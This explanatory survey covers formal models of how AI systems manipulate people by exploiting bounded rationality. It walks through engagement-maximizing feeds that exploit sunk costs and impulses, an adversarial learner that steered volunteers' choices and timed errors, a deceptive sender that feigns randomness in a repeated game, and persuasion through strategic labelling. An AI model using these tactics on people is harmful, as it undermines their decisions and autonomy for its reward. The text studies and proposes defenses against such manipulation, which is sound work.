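# Formal Models of AI Manipulation as Exploitation of Human Bounded Rationality

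## What a formal model of manipulation contains

A formal model of manipulation describes mathematically how one party influences another, precisely enough to work out when the influence happens, what it achieves and whether it should count as manipulation. In models of AI manipulation, the influencing party is a system such as a chatbot or a recommender (software that picks which video, post or product a person sees next), and the other party is a person with limited attention, memory and time to think. Economists developed part of the mathematics to study sellers and advisers who control what information a buyer gets, and computer scientists developed another part to study programs that learn from rewards.

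Carroll, Chan and colleagues note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) that philosophers have often described manipulation as influence that is neither coercion nor giving people reasons. Whether a formula captures this ordinary notion matters because engineers can train and audit a system only against what the formula measures. A formula that is too narrow will miss systems that exploit people's weaknesses, while one that is too broad will count good teaching as manipulation.

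### A video feed and its parts

Carroll and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a video feed that is rewarded in training for engagement, measured by users' clicks and viewing time. Such a feed might do best by nudging people into a long series, because viewers who have already put hours into a series tend to keep watching so that those hours aren't wasted. Psychologists call this the sunk cost fallacy. The hours are gone whether or not the viewer continues, so they are no reason to watch another episode.

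A formal model of this story needs a rule for how the viewer forms beliefs and makes choices, in which the hours already spent push the viewer towards the next episode. It may also include a benchmark, which is the belief or choice the viewer would have reached without that push, for instance by counting only the enjoyment still to come. The feed has a reward, here the minutes watched. The model also specifies the route of influence, in which the feed chooses episode one, the viewer spends an hour on it, and that hour makes a second more likely. Finally, the model needs a test for manipulation, since a feed that recommends an excellent film also raises the minutes watched.

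Not every model has all of these parts. Much of the disagreement in the field is over whether a model needs to include the viewer's error and the benchmark that defines it as an error.

### How a limited person chooses

Economic theory long assumed a chooser who knows the options, foresees their consequences and can calculate which is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon proposed replacing this chooser with one who has only the information and computing power that real organisms have. One of his examples was chess. He roughly estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle game allows about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations, but that a player who looks only for clearly winning positions can get by with examining fewer than a hundred. Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" two years later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's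 *Bounded Rationality*. His entry in an economics dictionary, *Rationality, bounded* (2008), defines it as "rational choice that takes into account the cognitive limitations of the decision-maker".

In one of Simon's examples, a man selling his house settles on $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time and he takes the first that is good enough, a strategy called satisficing. Simon considers only the seller, but a buyer who would have paid $25,000 and has found out the threshold could offer $15,000 and get the house. The seller's shortcut may still be sensible, because waiting is costly and the next buyer may never come, but now someone else can predict it and profit from it. For models of manipulation, bounded rationality therefore means choosing or reasoning under limits of attention, memory, computation or self-control that make a person's errors systematic enough to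 predict.

The formula that researchers most often use for an imperfect chooser is softmax choice. Economists call it logit quantal response. In machine learning it goes by Boltzmann rationality, and *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) describes it as the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning. If option *a* has value *v(a)* to the person, the probability of choosing it is

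$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\beta v(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta v(b)}}$$

where the sum runs over all the options and β, the precision, sets how rarely the person errs. Take two options, worth 1 and 0. At β = 0 the person picks at random, so the better option wins half the time. At β = 1 it wins with probability *e*/(*e* + 1), or 73%. At β = 4 the figure is about 98%, and as β grows without limit the person never errs. Only the difference in value counts, so options worth 101 and 100 give the same percentages. The size of the difference counts too, which means that a precision is meaningless until one knows the units of value.

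There are at least two ways to derive this formula. In *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, Feng, Ho and Tang (2023) describe a person who adds random noise to the value of each option and then picks the one that looks best. The noise can represent misjudgment or differences between people that the researcher cannot see. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) instead starts from Simon's satisficer and assumes we know only that her average result falls short of the best by some amount ε. Of the many patterns of choice that fit this description, softmax is the one that adds no further assumption, in the technical sense of having maximum entropy. The larger ε is, the lower the precision β. In the two-option example, an average shortfall of 0.27 corresponds to β = 1, and a shortfall of 0.02 to β = 4.

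But softmax cannot model a systematic preference for the worse of two options. For any precision β of zero or more, it predicts that people choose the better option at least half the time. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample from Tversky and Kahneman, the Linda problem. People read about a politically active philosophy graduate and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which cannot be the more probable. Horter and colleagues respond by varying β. When a language model acting as judge rates a person's chosen answer as probably biased, they lower β for that answer so that it counts for less in training. This is a good way to discount unreliable judgments, but it is less useful for predicting which way a person will err,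 because lowering β only moves the predicted probabilities of the two options closer to equal.

To make errors lean in a predictable direction, the modeler has to build them into how valuable each option seems. Suppose that switching the series off is worth 1 to the viewer and another episode is really worth 0, but that each episode already watched adds 0.3 to how valuable the next one seems. At β = 4, a viewer who has seen nothing yet starts an episode about 2% of the time. After three episodes the chance of carrying on is 40%, and after five it is 88%. The numbers are invented, but they show how a predictable error differs from noise, because the feed can raise the error rate from 2% to 88% by choosing what to show beforehand.

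### How the system comes to influence people

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program's rule for choosing an action in each situation is called its policy. After each action, the program receives a number called the reward, and training gradually changes the policy to favour actions that bring a larger total reward.

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes in detail. At each step, the policy picks an action based on the current state, the system collects a reward, and the state changes with probabilities that depend on the action. For a video feed, the state includes what the viewer likes, what she has seen, and how many episodes she has watched in a row. Engineers often model online advertising with a simpler setting called the contextual bandit, in which actions earn rewards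 but don't affect the next state. This assumes that recommendations don't change people, so in the model the system can never earn more reward by gradually changing them.

How much a system gains from manipulation can depend on its optimization horizon, the number of future steps whose reward counts when it chooses. Suppose a video feed is rewarded for the minutes a viewer spends on it. A good film brings 100 minutes tonight and 40 minutes of ordinary browsing on each of the next two evenings. The opening of a long series brings only 50 minutes tonight but 80 on each of the next two evenings, because the viewer feels bound to continue. A system that counts only tonight's minutes shows the film, while one that counts all three evenings shows the series, which brings 210 minutes in total against the film's 180.

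Researchers often use a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 instead of a sharp cutoff, multiplying each reward by γ once for every step of delay. At γ = 0 the system is myopic and optimizes only the immediate reward. In this example, the film has the higher discounted reward when γ is below about 0.72, and the series does when γ is above that.

The designer rewarded the feed for minutes watched, over a horizon that may have seemed sensible for business reasons, and told it nothing about sunk costs. The incentive to exploit them comes from how viewers behave, so it arises without anyone intending it. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has an incentive for some behavior if that behavior raises the reward it receives in training, whatever the designer had in mind. They also point out that a system may not act on an incentive. It may have too little data to discover the rewarded behavior,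 or training may settle on a policy that is decent but not optimal. A system whose outputs barely affect people has little to gain from trying to change them.

Systems with short horizons can manipulate people too. A feed that looks one step ahead can still learn that misleading headlines get clicks, and Carroll and colleagues think it plausible that some of the angry and sensational content on social media spreads for this reason, though they allow that supply and demand may also explain it. One of the original reasons for moving recommenders to long-term measures was to reduce clickbait. But a system that optimizes over many steps might make someone addicted, which it cannot do in a single step. Even a company that never trains on long-term reward may end up optimizing for it indirectly, by repeatedly retraining its short-horizon system and keeping the versions that earn most.

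Manipulative behavior can come from imitation as well as from incentives. Language models learn from text written by people, which contains plenty of manipulation, so they can reproduce it even when doing so earns no reward.

### When influence counts as manipulation

Carroll and colleagues name four possible elements of a definition of manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Some are much easier to formalize than others. An analyst can often derive a system's incentives from its training set-up. Covertness, the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them, is closer to the ordinary notion of manipulation, and they think it is probably a precondition. But covertness is hard to measure, because users can be wrong about how a system works, and asking whether it influenced them may itself prompt them to say yes.

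Existing definitions fall into two families. In the error-based family, to manipulate someone is to exploit their mistake. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) give a verbal definition of this kind in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They count a system's output as manipulative when it is likely to change what people think or do by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage the quality or autonomy of their decisions. Rational persuasion, by contrast, works through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. A formal version of the definition needs a model of the error and a benchmark. In the sunk-cost example, the benchmark is the 2% chance of watching, and the feed's gain from the viewer's mistake is the difference between 2% and 88%.

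Behavior alone may not reveal the mistake. Suppose a second viewer grows fond of the characters, so that each episode really does make the next one worth 0.3 more to her. Her choices match the first viewer's exactly, including the 88% after five episodes, but she is making no error and the feed is giving her what she enjoys. More generally, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) recounts Armstrong and Mindermann's result that the same behavior can fit both a sensible theory of a person's preferences and an absurd one in which the person is trying to frustrate them, and that preferring the simpler theory does not settle which is right. The paper suggests assuming that people make good use of limited mental resources, which narrows down the errors a modeler may attribute to them. This helps with errors that save effort. For other errors, the modeler needs outside evidence, such as what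 viewers say the next morning.

Definitions in the second family do without a model of error, and they come in two versions. In the incentive-based version, the analyst checks whether the system can raise its reward by changing the person. This involves drawing a causal diagram of the system's choices, the person's state and the reward, then looking for a path from the choices to the reward that passes through the person's state. In the baseline-based version, the analyst compares how the person's tastes or beliefs develop under the system with how they would have developed otherwise, and measures or penalizes the difference. Neither version requires the analyst to decide which of the person's choices are mistakes, which is a great advantage because there is usually no trustworthy psychological model of the user.

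Tests for an incentive to influence people do not distinguish good influence from bad. Carroll and colleagues mention a tutoring system that learns what order to set mathematics exercises in. It earns its reward by changing what students believe, so it has the incentive that the test detects, and it would be useless without that incentive. Baselines have a different weakness because someone must choose them. People's own starting point does not work as a baseline, since people change anyway and often for the better. Comparing them with life without the recommender requires deciding whether the alternative is a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's, or no platform at all. Each choice leads to a different judgment of the same feed. If users left to themselves would have drifted into more extreme politics, a system that matched the baseline would take them there too.

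Because of these differences, the two families can disagree about the same system. A myopic feed that picks misleading thumbnails exploits an error with every click, so it counts as manipulative under an error-based test. But it ignores future reward, so it has no incentive to alter the viewer's lasting tastes. A far-sighted feed might turn a bored viewer into a chess enthusiast by showing her good lessons, because enthusiasts come back. It exploits no identifiable error, but it has an incentive to change her, and her tastes end up far from what they would otherwise have been, so she has been manipulated according to either version of the second test.

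## Models of predictable human error and systems that learn to use them

Some researchers model human error by hand, with a rule for when a person makes a mistake. Others fit a neural network to people's recorded choices, then train a second program to find what makes the network choose badly.

### A viewer with two sets of preferences

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to a party host who puts out a bowl of potato chips. A guest who empties the bowl may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away instead of refilling it, and the host can't tell which from the empty bowl. The platform in their model likewise wants its users to be happy but can observe only how long they stay.

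The user has an impulsive self and a considered self, which the paper calls system 1 and system 2. The feed presents items one after another. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one without thinking. If it doesn't, the considered self decides whether to stay. An item appeals to the impulsive self with probability *p*, the content's moreishness. After each item, the considered self still wants more with probability *q*, the content's span. While it is interested, an item is worth *v* to it on average, and the same time spent elsewhere would be worth *W*. The considered self also decides whether to open the app, and it correctly estimates what a visit will be worth, including the part the impulsive self will control.

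A visit therefore has two stretches. The considered self stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that it is done, but the user can leave only when an item fails to trigger the impulse. This second stretch lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each of them costs her *W*. Her expected gain *S* and the expected session length *T* are

$$S=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p},\qquad T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

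If *S* would be negative she stays away, and both are zero.

If *W* = 1, *v* = 3 and *q* = 0.8, she wants five items and gains 2 from each. Suppose the platform varies only the moreishness.

| Moreishness *p* | Items per session *T* | User's gain *S* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The platform comes to exploit the impulsive self without setting out to. It tries slightly different feeds on different users, keeps whichever holds them longest, and so moves down the table. Engagement peaks at *p* = 10/11, where the user watches 15 items, three times as many as she wanted, and gains nothing. At the next step down, she quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever moreishness is the only thing that varies, the feed with the longest sessions leaves the user with a gain of exactly zero. They compare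 the sudden departure to going "cold turkey".

The platform cannot tell from session length whether moreishness is keeping the user on the feed, because better content also lengthens sessions. A feed with no moreishness and a span of 13/14 also keeps her for 14 items, but she gains 28 from them, compared with 1 from the 14 items in the table.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever maximizing engagement strictly conflicts with maximizing the user's gain, the most engaging content must be more moreish than the best content, or have a longer span and a lower value, or both. A long series of instructional videos has a longer span and a lower value when it replaces a short one that would have done the job. If *v* falls from 3 to 1.5 while *q* rises from 0.8 to 0.9, sessions double from 5 items to 10 and her gain halves from 10 to 5, even with *p* = 0. If no content is very moreish and all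 of it is about equally valuable, maximizing engagement does the user little harm. For example, if *p* never exceeds 0.1, all values lie within 0.1 of 3 and the best session lasts five items, she loses at most about 1.3 out of roughly 10.

Some moreishness can be good for her, since exciting content is often enjoyable on reflection too. Suppose each item's value is 3 + *p* instead of a constant 3. Her gain then rises from 10 to about 11.5 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.55, and falls after that. The feed with the longest sessions has *p* = 0.94 and again gives her no gain. A rule that minimized moreishness would therefore leave her worse off than a feed with *p* = 0.55.

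The layout of an app matters for the same reason. When a page shows several thumbnails, any one of them can trigger the impulse. If each does so independently with probability 0.2, the chance that at least one does is 67% with five thumbnails and 89% with ten. More options also give the considered self something better to choose, so there is a number that is best for the user, and the number that maximizes engagement tends to be higher. Kleinberg and colleagues found an exception in which more options made users both happier and quicker to leave.

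They suggest several ways for a platform to find out which kind of content it has. It can survey users after sessions of different lengths, or track how many people visit as well as how long they stay. It can also insert breaks and measure how viewing time changes. Suppose every tenth item is a pause that has no value, triggers no impulse and satisfies no curiosity. In the feed with *p* = 0.9, this cuts the average session from 14 items to about 10 and raises the user's gain from 1 to about 5. In the feed with *p* = 0, sessions barely change and the user loses a little. A large drop in viewing time is therefore evidence that people had been staying against their wishes.

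These results all follow from the consumption rule, and the paper contains no data from users. It cites experiments in which people induced by researchers to stay off social media appeared no less happy, and some of them happier. Those findings fit the model but don't test it. In the model, the considered self foresees the whole visit, so the platform can push the user's gain down to zero but no further. Real users may not have this protection. A user who believed that *p* was 0.5 when it was really 0.95 would expect to gain 9 but would actually lose 9. Calling the extra items an error also assumes that the considered self's preferences are the right standard. Behavioral welfare economics examines that assumption and whether data can distinguish errors from tastes.

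*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) examines how users can respond, using a two-preference model in which the considered self can steer the algorithm by refusing to engage. Its example is someone who wants calm music while working. Suppose lively tracks keep her listening for ten songs and calm ones for four. Even if she always accepts calm music, she must accept lively tracks less than 40% of the time for calm music to be the platform's better choice. Refusing that often takes discipline, and steering the algorithm is harder when many other users like lively music, because their behavior shapes its default suggestions.

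Real users seem to attempt this. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites an online experiment in which people changed their engagement to influence later recommendations, and gives the example of a listener who skips a guilty-pleasure song because she fears getting many similar ones. Most engagement is probably less deliberate. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views, especially in large volumes, disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, so algorithms learn from people's least reflective behavior.

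### An adversary trained on recorded choices

Kleinberg and colleagues wrote the error into their model by hand, whereas Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used a program to search for it.

They began by collecting data on people doing a simple task under ordinary conditions, and trained a recurrent neural network to predict each person's next choice. A recurrent network keeps a short list of numbers that summarizes what has happened so far. After every choice it updates the list and converts it into probabilities for the next choice with the softmax formula. Training adjusts the network's parameters Θ to minimize

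$$L(\Theta)=-\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log \pi^n_t(a^n_t)$$

where π is the probability that the network gave to the choice *a* that person *n* actually made on trial *t*. The networks were tiny. Dezfouli and colleagues used between three and ten units, depending on the task, partly because larger networks might predict badly in situations that the recorded data did not cover.

Next they froze the network and trained a reinforcement learner, the adversary, against it. At each step the adversary received the network's summary of the simulated person and decided what that person would see or be paid next. It earned a reward whenever the simulated person did what the researchers wanted. They trained it on simulated people because it needed far more practice than volunteers could give it. They then tested the finished adversary on new volunteers recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small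 online jobs. While each volunteer played, the network kept updating its summary of that person.

In one task, volunteers repeatedly chose between a left and a right square, and a smiling face appeared when a choice was rewarded. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares would give a reward. It tried to make people prefer one square, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each over the whole task. The network was trained on the choices of 484 people, and the adversary then played against 157 others. They chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with 50% for someone with no preference. Simulated people chose it 76.4% of the time.

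The adversary did this by placing payoffs on the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and using up the other square's payoffs when the person was unlikely to choose that one. Some simulated people tended to try the other square once, get nothing and go back, so the adversary put a payoff on that square immediately after each failed try, when they would miss it.

The weaknesses were specific to each learner, so a system that exploits people this way needs data about people. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each option is worth, and it steered the algorithm to the target 73.4% of the time. When they swapped the opponents, the adversary trained on human data steered Q-learning to the target only 55.2% of the time, and the one trained on Q-learning steered the simulated people there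 only 58.1% of the time.

It is less clear that the volunteers made a mistake. They saw one square pay more often than the other, and anyone who assumes that each square pays at a steady rate should favor that one. Their error, if it is one, was to assume that the payoffs did not depend on what they were about to do. Comparing their choices with the 50% baseline shows how far the adversary steered them, but not what a sensible player would have done with the same information.

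Errors are clearly defined in another of their tasks. People saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for the common kind, which made up 90% of them, and hold back for the rare kind. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it received no information about the individual volunteer, only the trial number and the count of shapes so far. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the network on 770 people who saw the shapes in random order and made 9.5 errors on average. They then tested the adversary on 139 others, who averaged 11.7. The adversary had moved most of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes, but not all of them, since a cluster of rare shapes would have made people more careful. The effect of 2.2 extra errors is small, but it occurred among people who were paying attention, because the researchers had excluded anyone with 32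 or more errors.

The remaining task was a ten-round trust game. In each round the volunteer receives 20 units and may give some of them to a partner. The experimenter triples this amount, and the partner decides how much to return. The network learned from 232 people whose partner returned random amounts. Dezfouli and colleagues then trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and tested it on 209 volunteers. They trained another to equalize the two players' totals and tested it on 155. The first earned significantly more than the random partner or the second adversary. It returned generous amounts at the start, cut them sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. The second adversary left a smaller gap between the players' totals than the random partner or the first adversary. If the volunteer invested 10 units, it returned about a third of the resulting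 30, so both ended the round with about 20.

These results come from real people doing short tasks for $0.40 plus, in the two tasks with payoffs, a cent for each smiling face or unit. They show that a program can learn to steer people by training on records of other people who were not facing an adversary. They don't show how well this works when people care about the decision and have time to think or friends to ask. In the choice and trust tasks, the effects on volunteers were also smaller than in simulation, which the researchers attribute partly to differences between the groups of volunteers. *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems* (2025) applies the method's central idea to people who decide with an AI adviser. It argues that a test of such a pair's robustness must include how the person responds, and its case study is an attack that depends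 on its timing within a sequence of decisions.

### Reasoning one level deeper

An investor in the trust game can protect herself by considering what her partner intends to do. If she sees that it has no reason to repay anything in the last round, she will keep her 20 units. But this protection depends on how far she can follow her partner's reasoning, which may include reasoning about her.

Cognitive hierarchy models limit how deeply each player reasons about the others. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which a player at level −1 reacts to events and has no model of anyone else. A player at level 0 assumes that others are at level −1 and infers what they want from their actions. A player at level 1 assumes that others are at level 0, so it can predict what they will conclude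 from anything it does. Because each player considers only opponents one level down, a player facing a deeper reasoner never considers the true explanation for its actions, and more evidence doesn't help her.

Their main example is a repeated game between two programs, a sender and a receiver. In each of 12 rounds, the sender offers the receiver a share of one unit of money, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way, and if it refuses, both get nothing. The receiver is at level 0 and believes it faces one of three simple senders. Two are selfish, one keeping at least 0.1 for itself and the other at least 0.5. Both open with very low offers and raise them after a refusal, so the receiver's best plan against them is to refuse until the offers improve. The third sender makes random offers, which refusing does nothing to improve, so the receiver should accept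 every one.

A level 1 sender uses this by pretending to be random. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a selfish sender would almost never make. Suppose the receiver starts out thinking the three types are equally likely. If a selfish sender would make this opening offer once in a thousand games and a random sender once in 11, then by Bayes' rule the receiver is now about 98% confident that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver keeps accepting, because a random sender is as likely to make a low offer as a high one. In the simulations, the receiver held the false belief through all 12 rounds, and the sender ended up with 40% to 70% more than the receiver had expected it to keep.

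The receiver errs because it considers too few possibilities, though it updates its beliefs about them correctly. Alon and colleagues define its loss as the difference between what it earns and what it would have earned had it reasoned two levels higher, where it could have detected the pretense. The receiver cannot compute this loss, so they approximate it by how much less it earns than it expected.

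A shallow receiver can notice this shortfall, and their proposal, the ℵ-IPOMDP, builds on that. An IPOMDP (interactive partially observable Markov decision process) is a standard framework for planning when one is unsure what the other players believe. The ℵ (aleph) labels opponents who are outside the receiver's model. After every round, the receiver runs two checks on each type of sender it can imagine. First, it simulates many games with that type, compresses each simulated sequence of offers with the file-compression program gzip, and looks at whether the real sequence compresses about as well. A sender that keeps repeating one low offer produces a sequence that compresses too easily to be random. Second, the receiver checks whether its total earnings lie within the range from the simulations. If a type fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game.

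When no type is left, the receiver concludes that it faces someone it cannot model and refuses every further offer, which costs the receiver money too. But a level 1 sender can simulate the receiver, so it foresees the refusal and has a reason to avoid it. In the simulations, senders still posed as random, but they had to vary their offers and make some decent ones. With one choice of settings, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. Alon and colleagues report similar findings for a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, where the fallback is the minimax strategy, which makes the worst possible outcome as good as it can be.

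The protection depends on how strict the checks are. Strict checks raise false alarms against a sender that is random, and because a random sender doesn't respond to refusals, refusing only loses the receiver money. Some settings cut the receiver's earnings against a deceptive sender by more than half compared with having no checks, and no single setting was best against every sender. A sender that reasons more deeply can also work out when the alarm will go off and stay just below that threshold. The mechanism therefore limits how much the sender can take but doesn't correct the receiver's false belief. Alon and colleagues suggest that an overactive alarm may help explain paranoid thinking without assuming that people read too much into others' minds.

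All of these players were programs, so it is a conjecture that people check others' behavior in this way. The premise that people reason to a limited depth has better support. *AVCORP* (2026), a paper on detecting deception, cites behavioral models suggesting that people mostly stop at first- or second-order reasoning about others. If so, a machine would need to reason only one or two steps further to have the level 1 sender's advantage.

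Reasoning deeply isn't enough for a deceiver, which also has to estimate its target's depth of reasoning. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) models this estimate as a guess that may be wrong. A system that overestimated someone would plan around suspicions the person doesn't have. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that an agent must recognize which game it is playing. An agent that reasons deeply about the wrong game will act confidently and badly. In the ultimatum game, the modelers gave the sender the rules and an exact copy of the receiver's reasoning, but in conversation a system would have to infer both.

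Researchers are starting to vary depth in AI models directly. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) has vision-language models, which process images as well as text, play a subject whose behavior another participant interprets. In the competitive version, a subject that doesn't model the participant's beliefs goes straight to the box with the reward, while one that does should give misleading signals. Alon and colleagues have the weaker party notice that something is wrong, whereas *AVCORP* aims to train a detector that can follow the deceiver's nested reasoning, using conversations labeled with 37 tactics from theories of deception. The detector is meant to protect AI agents that a user or another agent might deceive.

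## Persuading people for whom attention is costly

The receiver in Alon and colleagues' game went wrong because it never considered the true explanation for the sender's offers. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, study a receiver without that weakness. She knows what the sender wants and how he chose his evidence, and she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. The sender can still steer her, even though he never lies.

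### The prosecutor and the judge

In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. She considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both initially put that probability at 0.3. The prosecutor designs the investigation by deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the experts, and the law requires him to report the full outcome.

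Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. Without an investigation, the judge acquits them all. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of these 60 are guilty, so the judge's posterior probability of guilt is exactly 0.5 and she convicts. She knows that the other 40 are innocent and acquits them. She convicts 60% of the defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

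The prosecutor cannot change the judge's average belief. She ends at 0.5 in 60% of cases and at 0 in the other 40%, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is her prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this condition Bayes plausibility and prove that it is the only limit on what a sender can do to a rational receiver's beliefs. The prosecutor gains because the judge convicts once her belief reaches 0.5. Raising it further would not help him, and lowering it from 0.3 to 0 does not hurt him, since she would have acquitted anyway.

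The judge doesn't benefit from the investigation. Without it, she decides 70 cases in 100 correctly. With it, she is right about all 40 defendants she acquits and 30 of the 60 she convicts, which is also 70.

The result assumes that the prosecutor commits to an investigation in advance and reports whatever it finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is a fair approximation in several settings. American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favors the accused, medical journals require researchers to register trials before enrolling anyone, and schools set their grading policies before they grade. A sender who cannot commit never gains more than one who can, so 60% is an upper limit. A shop's ranking algorithm is like a grading policy because its rule is set before any particular product comes up, but customers rarely see the rule.

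### What attention costs

In the prosecutor example, reading the report takes the judge no effort. *Persuasion with Rational Inattention* (Bloedel and Segal, 2019) opens with Herbert Simon's 1971 observation that in an information-rich world, the recipient bears most of the cost of information. If reading the report takes even a little effort, the prosecutor's plan fails. Following the report doesn't make the judge right any more often than acquitting everyone would, so she has no reason to read it and acquits everyone.

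Rational inattention, a model that economists owe to Christopher Sims, describes a person who weighs the cost of processing information against its use and ignores some of it on purpose. She doesn't take in the sender's message *X* exactly but forms a perception *M* of it, and she decides beforehand how accurate that perception will be. Her cost is proportional to the uncertainty that it removes:

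$$\text{cost}=\kappa\,[H(X)-H(X\mid M)],\qquad H(X)=-\sum_x P(x)\ln P(x)$$

*H* is entropy, which measures her uncertainty about which message the sender sent, and *H(X | M)* is her average remaining uncertainty after she forms her perception. With two equally likely messages, a perception that is right 75% of the time has an attention cost of 0.13κ, and one that is right 98% of the time has an attention cost of 0.60κ.

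Suppose the messages are labels on products, and a label tells the buyer that the product is worth *x* to her on average, after subtracting the price. Her best plan is to buy with probability

$$p(x)=\frac{q\,e^{x/\kappa}}{q\,e^{x/\kappa}+1-q}$$

where *q* is her overall rate of buying. This is softmax choice with precision 1/κ, tilted towards whatever she does most often. She chooses *q* too, in view of all the labels the shop uses, so her error rate depends on the display. A receiver who simply chooses with error has a fixed precision instead.

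### Detail that helps and detail that distracts

Bloedel and Segal (2021), in *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, work out how a sender should inform a receiver for whom attention takes effort. Persuasion models usually simplify the problem by replacing the evidence with a recommended action, but that fails here because the receiver would sometimes ignore the recommendation.

An invented shop shows the effects. Its products are worth +6, +2, −2 or −6 to the buyer, and these make up 20%, 20%, 30% and 30% of the stock. Attention costs κ = 1. A buyer who knows nothing buys nothing, because the average product is worth −0.8. The shop can label its products in four ways:

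- Full detail gives each kind of product its own label.
- Plain advice has one "buy" label for the good products and one "don't buy" label for the bad ones.
- Detailed warnings keep the single "buy" label but mark −2 and −6 separately.
- Inflated praise puts "buy" on everything except the −6 products.

The formulas above give these results. The first three columns count outcomes per 1,000 visits, and the others are averages per visit.

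| Display | Purchases | Bad products bought | Good products missed | Value to buyer | Attention cost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full detail | 388 | 24 | 36 | 1.47 | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| Plain advice | 396 | 7 | 11 | 1.53 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Detailed warnings | 417 | 27 | 10 | 1.50 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Inflated praise | 607 | 261 | 54 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

An adviser who wants the buyer to choose well, but doesn't bear the burden of her effort, prefers plain advice to full detail. With full detail she makes 60 mistakes, nearly all on products worth +2 and −2, where little is at stake and she looks less closely. If the adviser merges these with the ±6 products, using one label for good products and one for bad, the labels are worth +4 and −4 on average. Neither label has low stakes, so the buyer looks more closely overall and makes only 18 mistakes. In Bloedel and Segal's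 general model, the adviser merges the medium- and high-stakes cases and reveals the low-stakes ones in full. Bloedel's *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* describes this as giving a definitive recommendation where the right action is clear-cut and leaving the receiver to learn for herself elsewhere.

Simplifying the message helps only because it lets the adviser get the buyer to put in more effort. Bloedel and Segal show that full disclosure is best if she has a fixed budget of attention, since she already uses all of it as the adviser would like. The adviser also needs to be able to commit in advance to how he will disclose information. Otherwise, even a well-meaning adviser is tempted to exaggerate the stakes to get her attention, and the most he can credibly tell her is whether to buy.

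A shop that earns money on every sale prefers detailed warnings to plain advice because it sells more with them, including 27 bad products instead of 7. This happens because *p(x)* is S-shaped. Under plain advice, the buyer buys a "don't buy" product 1.2% of the time. Splitting that label lowers the rate to 0.2% for the −6 products but raises it to 8.8% for the −2 products, for an average of 4.5%. The average rises because the curve bends upwards at the bottom. It bends the other way at the top, so splitting the "buy" label would lose sales. The buyer also attends less overall, because many of her possible mistakes are now mild. In Bloedel and Segal's terms, the sender distracts the receiver with details about the cases where their interests differ.

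Inflated praise adds the prosecutor's trick of mixing bad cases in with good ones. If reading took the buyer no effort, the shop could also put "buy" on five-ninths of the −6 products and sell 867 products per 1,000 visits. But the products labeled "buy" would then be worth nothing to her on average, so a buyer who finds reading an effort would ignore the labels and leave. Costly attention can therefore force a shop to be more informative, and Bloedel and Segal find that higher attention costs tend to have this effect.

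### Withholding information to help

*Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) studies this problem with a well-meaning sender. It proves that full information is always best for the receiver's decisions if and only if there is just one issue to learn about. With several issues, the sender may withhold some information so that the receiver attends to the rest. The receiver's effort depends on what she learns about the world, whereas in Bloedel and Segal's model it goes into deciphering the sender's message. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei consider their own assumption the better fit for someone working through available data.

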